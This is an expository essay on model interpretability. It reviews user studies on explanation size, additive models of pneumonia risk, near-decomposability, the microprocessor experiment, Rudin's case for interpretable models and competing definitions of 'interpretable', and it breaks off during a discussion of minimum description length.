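For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest score, based on a participant's marks, matched the model's choice. Guessing would give 25 percent. People missed more concepts as the lists grew, but the predictions hardly changed. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, so these results give no particular reason to set the limit at 32.

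The limit comes mainly from a separate question, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, then asked which size they preferred. 28 percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16, 21 percent chose 32 and only 6 percent chose 64. Nobody had to work with 64 concepts, so the experiment can't show whether people do worse with 64 than with 32. The computer also did all the adding, so participants' errors came from misjudging what was in the photograph, and the experiment didn't test whether they could combine the concepts themselves.

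### Parts, steps and interactions

The size of a model can mean how many parts it has, how many steps a person needs for one prediction, or how many interactions there are between parts. Two parts interact if the effect of one depends on what the other does. The hospital's decision tree has over a million parts but needs only twenty steps per patient. The chain of ten parabolas has few parts and few steps, but each parabola's effect on the final output depends on all the others. If each parabola had its own input and the network only added the results, the network would have about as many parts and steps but no interactions.

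### A formula for how readable a formula is

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, surveyed people on mathematical expressions. They collected 334 responses from university staff and students and from users of Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Four were about simulatability, such as estimating the value of

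$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

for $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$, which is about −41. The other four were about decomposability, such as whether a formula stays within bounds as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 90 percent of the answers are right and the average confidence is 0.8, the score is 72 out of 100. They then fitted a formula that predicts this score:

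$$M=79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_{nao}-4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the expression, and $n_o$ is the number of operations alone. The term $n_{nao}$ counts non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, roots and powers, and $n_{naoc}$ counts how often one of these applies directly to the result of another.

The short expression $\sin(\cos(\sqrt{x}))$ has four components. Three are operations, all non-arithmetic, and there are two direct compositions. Its score is

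$$79.1-0.8-1.5-10.2-9.0=57.6.$$

The longer expression $2a+3b+5c+7d$ has 15 components, including seven operations, but all of these are additions and multiplications. Its score is

$$79.1-3.0-3.5=72.6.$$

The expression with almost four times as many components therefore gets the better score. Wrapping a sine around another sine lowers the score by 8.6 points, while adding one more variable to a sum lowers it by 0.9.

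The formula accounts for interactions only when one operation is applied directly to the result of another. It gives $x^2+y^2$ and $(x^2+1)^2$ the same score, 69.4, although the second expression squares a term that already contains a square and the first only adds two squares. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks usually add the outputs of several curves before applying the next curve, so the largest penalty would rarely apply to them, however many layers they had.

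The formula is also imprecise. It accounts for about half the variation in the scores, and its average error of 26 percent is larger than the gap between the two worked examples. The score mixes ability with confidence and doesn't account for how long people took. The survey's formulas were shallow and had at most four variables, so it isn't safe to extend the result to large models. For example, the bird model's total for one species has 112 products and a constant, and the formula gives it a score of about −123, although the lowest possible score is 0.

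### Explanations that made players worse

A readable explanation can do harm if it is too complicated. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had a program learn winning rules for noughts and crosses. They then taught people the rules in a disguised version of the game that replaced rows and columns with islands and resources, so that players couldn't rely on experience.

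The rules depend on pairs. A player has a pair if two of the three cells in a line are hers and the third is empty. The program learned a rule for each of three kinds of position:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you able to use the two-move rule afterwards.

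Every player took a test of 15 positions, trained on nine more and then took a second test. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules. Ai and colleagues compared 29 players with explanations and 29 without, chosen because their results on the first test were close to average.

The explanations made no difference for positions with a win in one move. For wins in two moves, players who had seen them did better on the second test than those who hadn't (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, players who had seen them did worse after training than before (p = 0.005), even though the rules they had studied were correct and made of simple parts.

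Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window": an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule is easy to learn but saves no work. The three-move rule does save work, but it has seven clauses once the two-move rule inside it is written out, which is too many to learn.

To estimate how many clauses people can learn, they assume that a learner searches through possible sets of rules. With $m$ rule templates, $p$ basic concepts and at most $j$ conditions per clause, there are up to

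$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

possible sets of $n$ clauses. In the game, $m$ is 4 and both $p$ and $j$ are 2, so each clause multiplies the number by 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. When players described their strategies in writing, those from Mechanical Turk rarely got beyond two clauses, and students rarely got beyond four.

This is good evidence that an explanation can be harmful, but weaker evidence for the exact limits. Ai and colleagues took the limits from players in the same experiment, and only one rule exceeded them. That rule also covered the hardest positions and contained another rule, so length, difficulty and interaction increased together. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the final student comparison had only nine players.

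### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, changed the number of visible parts while keeping the model's answers the same. Their participants worked with a linear model that predicted apartment prices in New York. One version used two features:

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

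Another model kept these weights and added six more features, such as the distance from a school. For the apartments in the experiment, both models predicted the same prices, rounded to the nearest \$100,000. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. After practicing on ten apartments, both groups guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. People who could see all eight weights were worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way with 750 new participants and lower prices. The additional weights made the model's predictions harder to guess, even though they were all readable.

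Seeing the weights also didn't help people notice the model's mistakes. The model valued a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about \$1.5 million, because it added \$350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment with 800 people, a message pointing out the layout eliminated the difference between the groups.

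They tested only two and eight features, and the model's form may have mattered too. The eight-feature version gave a negative weight to the number of rooms, which people may have found confusing or thought was wrong. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) reports ratings in which people found a linear model with 14 features harder to understand than a model with six readable values and an unexplained remainder that made up 10 percent of the prediction. The remainder apparently bothered them less than the longer list of features, but the ratings don't show whether they could have predicted either model's output.

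The number of features doesn't matter for every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that it affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

### Longer rules and longer calculations

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) separately varied several kinds of explanation length. They invented rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables to an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy in rainy weather. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed the answers of the 367 who had passed the practice questions.

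The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly. Where there are two figures, they are for the two kinds of recommendation.

| What increased | Sizes tested | Extra time for each addition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of rules | 2, 5, 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Items in each recommendation | 2, 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| Newly defined concepts | 1, 3, 5 | about 6 seconds |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2, 3, 4, 5 | no significant effect |

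The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both kinds of recommendation, but the effects of lines and items were significant for only one. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues asked people to put accuracy before speed.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a new concept had a name and a line of its own than when the rules spelled out its definition. The names in a concept bottleneck may therefore take some effort to use. But the concepts in this experiment were new to the participants, and Lage and colleagues mention earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognized sometimes saved time.

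People also took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when they had to say whether changing one fact would affect the result than when they only had to apply the rules. Questions about changes are closer than a single calculation to what a doctor wants from a model.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people run models by hand to measure the effect of the number of steps. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models that turn their total into a probability) and small neural networks. Participants first worked out the answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer would perform for each input. In one decision tree, an input that reached an answer at depth 5 needed 17 operations,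 and one at depth 10 needed 32.

For the regressions and networks, people filled in worksheets that showed what to multiply and where to write the result. The worksheets for one network with two inputs contained 18 multiplications. As the number of operations grew, people took longer and made more mistakes. Slack and colleagues report that the largest networks, with only five inputs, were too much for people to handle.

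### Studies of concept bottleneck models

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models on 705 people. They limited each model to six concepts to make it easier to use. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model was right about eight of the ten emails each person saw. People were right 76 percent of the time without help, 81 percent with the model's answer alone and 83 percent when they could also see its concepts. The difference between 81 and 83 percent was not significant. But on emails the model had classified wrongly, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer.

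In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the concepts helped only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and changed the concepts to see what would happen. Every model had six concepts, so the results don't show whether concepts would still help if a model had 30 or 112 of them.

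Some evidence suggests that people learn how such a model behaves. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that participants changed fewer concepts as they gained experience. The paper interprets this as a sign that they were building a mental picture of the model, though it notes that some may have lost interest. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people name individual concepts and find the image that didn't belong to a concept. Someone could do both tasks perfectly and still be unable to predict the model's answers.

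The people who built Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and sparse transformers also produced the main demonstrations that these networks are readable. Those demonstrations are weak evidence about how well anyone else could predict what such a network will do.

### Which kind of size matters

The clearest evidence is that people make more errors as the number of operations increases, which Slack and colleagues found across very different kinds of models. For a decision tree, they counted only the nodes that a given input passes through, so a large tree with short paths counts as easy.

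The effect of the number of parts is harder to isolate, because adding a part often adds a step. Someone working out the eight-feature apartment price has to do eight multiplications as well as read eight weights. Parts that people can skip seem to add little time. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, readers could quickly skip lines that didn't apply, and each extra line added only about a second.

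Interactions between parts are probably the hardest thing to follow, but the evidence is indirect. Virgolin and colleagues found that directly composing operations lowered scores more than anything else they counted. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed readers far more than new lines did, but readers also had to use every new concept to reach the answer, which added steps. A better test would give one group ten curves to add and another group the same ten curves in a chain, then ask both to predict the effect of changing an input.

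### Calculators, teams and time

Most of these participants worked alone for about a minute on each question. People who study a model seriously have computers, colleagues and perhaps months, and some of the limits would disappear under better conditions. With a calculator and enough patience, anyone could work out the eight-feature apartment price exactly, and with a plotting program they could answer most of Virgolin and colleagues' questions. The players in the island game had to remember the rules, so a printed copy might have prevented the harm. More time would also help with long lists of rules, since Lage and colleagues' participants were slower with them but no less accurate.

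A lack of tools is a weaker explanation for other results. Slack and colleagues' participants had worksheets and could use a calculator, but they still made more mistakes as the calculations grew. A second person checking the work would catch many of those mistakes. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, the computer already did the arithmetic, so only recognizing the concepts better would have helped. A calculator would not have helped the people who accepted the inflated price of the apartment with three bathrooms, because they needed someone to point out its strange layout, as the message in the later experiment did.

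A person can use a tool to calculate a model's output without understanding the model. Software, including AI systems, could find patterns in the hospital's tree for a doctor, but she would still need to follow those patterns herself.

Teams can divide the work most easily when a model only adds. A hundred people could split the 62 hours of multiplication in the bird model's final layer, finish in under 40 minutes and add up their subtotals. Each could also say exactly how much her own concepts contributed. Ten people who each studied one parabola in the chain of ten could get the right output by passing each result to the next person, but none could tell from her own parabola whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the final result.

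## When do readable parts give an understanding of the whole?

Models that only add are also the best evidence that readable parts can be enough. An additive model with $n$ inputs computes a score

$$s=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f$ is a curve for one input. If the answer is a probability, the model converts the score with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Anyone who has read a curve knows how much its input adds to the score, whatever the other inputs are.

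### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions.

Another program in the comparison learned if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied asthma patients the treatment that was saving them.

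The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a less accurate model with weights they could read and change.

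Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 inputs, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, on data from the same project. It also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see it in a plot. Other plots showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had no rules about them.

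The plots also showed an oddly shaped curve for heart rate. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal heart rate as 0. This is strong evidence for the value of readable parts, because the researchers found problems they hadn't been looking for.

### A fever at 45 and at 86

In an additive model, a given value of a feature always adds the same amount to the score, but its effect on the probability depends on the values of the other features. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the score. Being 86 adds 0.35, and being under 50 subtracts 0.27. The average patient has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of dying. If nothing else is unusual, the fever raises the predicted risk from 14 to 30 percent for someone aged 86, and from 8 to 19 percent for someone aged 45.

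The shape of a curve also depends on which other inputs the model had during training, as does the weight for vaccination in Lipton's example. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has separate curves for the number of hospital stays in the past 3 months, 6 months and 12 months, and in total. A new stay moves a patient along all four curves, so someone who reads only one curve would underestimate or overestimate the stay's effect.

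### Adding pairs of inputs

Separate curves can't capture some patterns. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest. A model with only one curve for age and one value for cancer can move the whole age curve up or down for cancer patients, but it can't reverse the curve's slope.

To deal with this, *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a small number of terms $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ that each depend on two inputs. A person can read each term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the term's effect on the score.

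A model with $n$ inputs has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 1,035 for 46 inputs and 4,950 for 100. If a model with 100 inputs used every pair, a person would have to combine the age curve with 99 heat maps to find the effect of age. The pneumonia model uses only 10 pairs, so a single curve still gives the whole effect of most of its inputs.

With those 10 pairs, it was the most accurate model in the comparison, though the differences were small. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The chance was 85.7 percent with the pairs and 85.4 percent without them, compared with 84.6 percent for a random forest and 84.3 percent for logistic regression.

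The readmission model is much larger, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients, one of whom had a 93 percent predicted chance of returning to hospital. That patient's six terms add about 1.5 to the score, but going from the average rate of 9 percent to 93 percent requires an increase of about 5, so the other terms account for about 70 percent of it. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that fewer than a hundred are often relevant to a given patient. A doctor could probably work through a hundred terms for one patient, but she would still know little about how the model scores other patients.

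The two hospital models suggest that readable parts make a whole model understandable only when there are few enough of them to read, they interact so little that a person can mostly consider them one at a time, and each means the same thing in every context. The pneumonia model nearly meets all three conditions, while the readmission model has too many parts. The chain of ten parabolas has few parts, but they interact too much. Because of leakage, a concept score can mean different things in different photographs.

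### Rooms and cubicles

A system with many parts can still be understandable if the parts form groups. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact only weakly. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, walls between rooms that let a little heat through, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

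Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room will be at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

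This saves a lot of work. If there are 10 rooms with 10 cubicles each, the building has 100 cubicles and 4,950 pairs of cubicles. Someone who studies one room at a time has to consider 45 pairs of cubicles in each of the 10 rooms, plus 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 pairs altogether. The saving is greater with more levels.

Simon writes that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of all the systems one can imagine. He explains this with a story about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by customers. One assembles each watch directly from 1,000 parts, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other first makes stable units of ten parts, so he loses little work when interrupted. If the chance of interruption is one percent at each part, the second watchmaker finishes a watch about 4,000 times faster. Similarly, complex things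 evolve sooner if they can form from stable units.

It isn't clear that this argument applies to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't have to finish one unit before starting the next. Simon warns that if important systems are complex but not organized in this way, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

A nearly decomposable system should have most of its strong connections inside its units. The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer has far more edges to the rest of the network than within the circuit, but many of those outside edges may be too weak to matter on most texts.

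Weak connections can still be important, however. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. Heat flow is roughly linear, so a room's average temperature is enough to predict most of its effect on neighbouring rooms. But suppose one cubicle has a sprinkler that turns on at 70°C and floods the floor. A room with an average of 30°C may or may not contain a cubicle that hot, so one average per room is no longer enough. Neural networks contain many such thresholds, and a connection that hardly matters on average may determine the output for a particular input.

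### A chip with 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system with perfectly known parts. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it started up three video games. The chip has 3,510 transistors, all of one type, and the simulation gives the state of each at every moment. They then analyzed it with the standard methods of neuroscience.

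In one experiment, researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time to see whether each of three games would still start. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and another 186 were each needed by only one game. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and aren't specific to any game, but a researcher could easily conclude from the results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

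Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors followed the brightness closely. The researchers examined five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The transistors were probably responding to different stages of the game.

Engineers understand the same chip very well because they know it at several levels. At the top level, the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which each store eight binary digits. The adder that does this is made of smaller adders for single digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An engineer who works with the adder needs to know what it does, but not how the gates do it. The description "it adds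 two numbers" covers all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

A random function of 16 inputs has just as many combinations, but no phrase describes its output for all of them. The levels make the chip understandable, and its designers put them there deliberately. A trained network may not have such levels, and if it does, researchers have to find them.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiments would have told them more if the chip had been doing only one kind of calculation at a time, or if they had known to look for adders. Gao and colleagues use simple coding tasks to try to isolate one calculation in this way. But researchers who study a trained network rarely know what the equivalent of an adder would be. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual approach as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, guess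 what each part does, test the guess by intervening, and start again if it fails. The chip experiments show that the test must be demanding, because deleting a "Donkey Kong transistor" does stop the game.

### Correcting one concept

Readable parts can be useful even if nobody understands the whole model. For example, a person can correct a concept bottleneck model while it is working on a case. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the knee model's ten predicted concepts with their true values, its typical error (root mean square) fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale of 0 to 3.

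The true values came from the dataset and were mostly a single radiologist's judgements. This suggests a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say proving it would take more careful studies with people. Corrections also substantially reduced the bird models' error rates, which were 20 to 24 percent beforehand, but a large reduction required correcting several groups of concepts.

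They corrected bird concepts in groups because the concepts overlap. Suppose a model wrongly scores a crow's wings as brown. If a person corrects only the score for "black wings", the wings will be scored as both brown and black, a combination the model may never have encountered in training. Correcting all the wing colours together avoids this. But if a shadow caused the error and also affected the scores for the beak and tail, those will still be wrong.

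Correcting a model's concept scores can even make its answer worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with very little weight on getting the concepts right, giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error. Its later layers had learned to use scores that didn't quite match the concepts they were named after.

Koh and colleagues also tried replacing the three-layer network that turns concepts into grades with a single linear layer. The linear version was easier to read and about as accurate before corrections, but corrections helped it less. They couldn't explain why. This result is a good reason to test whether corrections work in a given model instead of inferring it from how readable the model is.

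### Editing one part and tracing one error

Editing a part changes the model for everyone, unlike correcting a concept, which changes the answer for one case. In an additive model, it is easy to work out whose predictions an edit will affect. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They shift every term so that it averages zero across patients, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall.

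Suppose 10 percent of patients have asthma and the asthma term makes their scores 0.3 lower than everyone else's. After the shift, the term contributes −0.27 for these patients and +0.03 for the others. Removing it therefore raises the scores of asthma patients by 0.27 and lowers everyone else's by 0.03, a small side effect that anyone can calculate in advance.

Removing the asthma term may still not be enough. If an asthma patient also has chronic lung disease, the lung disease curve still lowers their predicted risk. The edit also stops the model from treating asthma as protective without making it treat asthma as a risk. Asthma patients are at much higher risk than others if they don't get intensive care, but the data can't show how much higher because nearly all of them received it. A doctor would have to choose the new value.

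The effects of an edit are much harder to predict in a network with several layers. A channel in a sparse transformer may be part of several circuits, so changing it to fix one behaviour can disturb others. One check is to measure the loss on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues did this when they simplified the bracket circuit, and found that the loss rose by 0.0007 per token. But an average can hide a serious problem, because the same rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a rise of 0.7 on one token in a thousand, which would halve the probability of the right token there.

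How easily a doctor can trace an error also depends on the model. If an additive model gives a healthy patient a high risk, she can list the terms in order of size and may find that someone typed 400 hospital visits instead of 40. In a concept bottleneck model, she can find out which concept led to a wrong answer, but if the concept score is itself wrong, she can't trace the error further because the image network that produced the score is unreadable. In a deep Kolmogorov-Arnold network, she can follow the numbers back to the inputs, but many of them will be sums without names, and she may not be able to tell which one is wrong.

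### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should make such decisions with models that are interpretable from the start. The common alternative is to train a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to understand, and then build a second model to explain it. Rudin points out that the second model can't be completely faithful to the first, because if it were, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user doesn't know which.

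An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but misstate how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only criminal history and age, which correlate with race in the data.

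COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. The system leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She compares it with a model that has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
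- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A computer found these rules in the data, and Rudin reports that they predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can apply them, notice that they ignore the current crime, and object to the use of age and sex. People can therefore argue about what the model actually does, though being readable doesn't make the rules fair.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful inputs such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. She had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

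The pneumonia results support her, since the additive model did slightly better than the random forest. But the simplest model isn't always good enough. On another dataset from the 1990s project, neural networks scored 86 percent on the same measure of accuracy, while logistic regression scored only 77 percent. Language is harder still, because sparse transformers need far more computation than ordinary transformers of similar ability.

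Rudin's argument is also about whole models, so it gives little support to large models that merely have readable parts. She notes that people can handle only about seven things at once, and she values sparse models because they let people see how the variables work together. People can consider the three rules together, but not a network's 79,400 curves. Someone would have to summarize the network, and the summary could be unfaithful in the way she describes.

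### AI systems that read models for people

An AI system could read millions of parts and write the summary. Language models already label individual concepts, neurons and weights, with mixed results.

More accurate labels alone wouldn't make a model understandable, because a person might still have a million of them to read. An AI reader would have to produce a description short enough for a person to learn and precise enough for her to predict the model's answers without asking the AI. It would also have to identify where the description stops being accurate and which parts of the model each claim depends on, so that someone could check the claims.

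The hospital's tree is a relatively easy case. Suppose an AI reads all of it and writes a much smaller tree with 20 endings. An ordinary program can compare the two trees exactly by pairing each of the 20 endings with each of the large tree's 1,048,576. That makes about 21 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The program can list every kind of patient for whom the trees disagree. The doctor doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it works, because the checking program is simple enough for people to verify. Mathematicians came to trust the proof of the four-colour theorem in much the same way.

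Comparing a summary exactly with the model it describes can take far too long for a random forest, and nobody has a practical way to do it for a large language model. In these cases, people can test the summary only on examples. If it predicts 100 random cases correctly, one can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong less than about 3 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it is wrong less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 correct predictions in a row. A computer can make that many predictions only if the summary is precise enough to run as a program, and even then the result applies only to cases like those tested.

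The choice of examples matters as much as the number. Many of the circuits in Drori's replication worked on sentences about a man and a woman but failed when both people had the same gender. A second AI could look for cases like these, where the summary and the model disagree, and people could check any it found by running the model. If it found none, they would have to decide whether the summary was right or the search was poor, because two AI systems with similar training might overlook the same things.

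*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists automated interpretability as one of six main research directions, and covers proposed guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis. The survey lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying models' internal mechanisms. It also describes recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. An AI-written summary of a model should meet the same standard, so outsiders need access to the model as well as the summary.

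We can find out how far to trust an AI reader by testing it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording recommend the microprocessor for testing neuroscience methods, and it would suit an AI reader too. Given only a chip's transistors and their connections, the AI should be able to find the registers and the adder and explain how the chip carries out an instruction. The chip would need a new, unpublished design, because an AI that had read about the 3,510-transistor MOS 6502 could describe it from memory.

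Someone also has to check that people understand the summary, because the apartment experiments showed that people can see accurate information about a model and still predict it badly. The doctor should read the AI's description of the hospital tree, then predict without the AI's help what the tree will do with patients she hasn't seen. If she can't, the AI may have to write a better description. But some models have no short description, and then the most useful thing the AI could do is tell her so.

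## What should "interpretable" mean for a whole model?

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) uses decision trees with a small linear model at the end of each path. It counts these trees as decomposable "even if they grow big", but simulatable only if they aren't too deep. A large tree is therefore interpretable in one of Lipton's senses but not another, and a developer could truthfully advertise it as interpretable without saying which sense they meant.

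Researchers and philosophers have proposed other definitions, and the hospital's tree helps compare them. Suppose the tree uses 60 yes-or-no facts about each patient, each of its 1,048,575 questions has a clear label, and nobody has written a summary of the whole tree.

The field hasn't settled on a definition of "interpretable". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds many intriguing results in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, but little consensus on an overall framework. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts.

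### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person can know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

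A person can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors when they compared the results. They knew the algorithm, but not exactly how each package carried it out. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

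Creel's view of neural networks supports the distinction between readable parts and an understandable whole. A patient person could trace how every neuron in a small network responds to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel writes that a map of the parts is "insufficient" when the parts are tiny, simple and numerous.

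She also objects to judging a whole model by whether someone can step through one prediction, as Lipton's working test seems to allow. By that standard, an enormous program could count as transparent because someone can follow one path that leads immediately to an error message.

Her categories are less helpful for deciding how much knowledge is enough. A list of a million rules states how the hospital's tree turns facts into answers, but she gives no measure of how high-level the rules have to be. She also notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that trains the model and one that the model learns, and she applies functional transparency to both. An engineer who knows only the training procedure has functional transparency for the training algorithm but not for the learned one.

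### A short, faithful description

Another approach is to measure how briefly someone can describe what the model does. Statisticians have a principle for this called minimum description length. It adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to make it exact. For a model that answers yes or no, with $n$ possible inputs, a simple version is

$$L=L(E)+(m+1)\log_2 n,$$

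where $L(E)$ is the length of the explanation in bits and $m$ is the number of inputs for which it is wrong. Naming one input takes $\log_2 n$ bits, and one more number of the same length gives the number of exceptions.

A full table of outputs for a network with ten on-or-off inputs, like the engineer's, takes 1,024 bits. The explanation "on if six or more are on" has 24 characters, or 192 bits at 8 bits each. If the network follows this rule except for ten combinations, where it is off instead of on, listing those exceptions adds 110 bits. The whole description then takes 302 bits, less than a third of the table.

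The explanation "always off" takes only 80 bits, but it is wrong for 376 combinations. Counting those errors brings the total to 3,850 bits, which is longer than the table. Adding detail to an explanation can also reduce its total. For example, a phrase covering all ten exceptions to the rule about six inputs would shorten that rule's total if the phrase had 12 characters or fewer.

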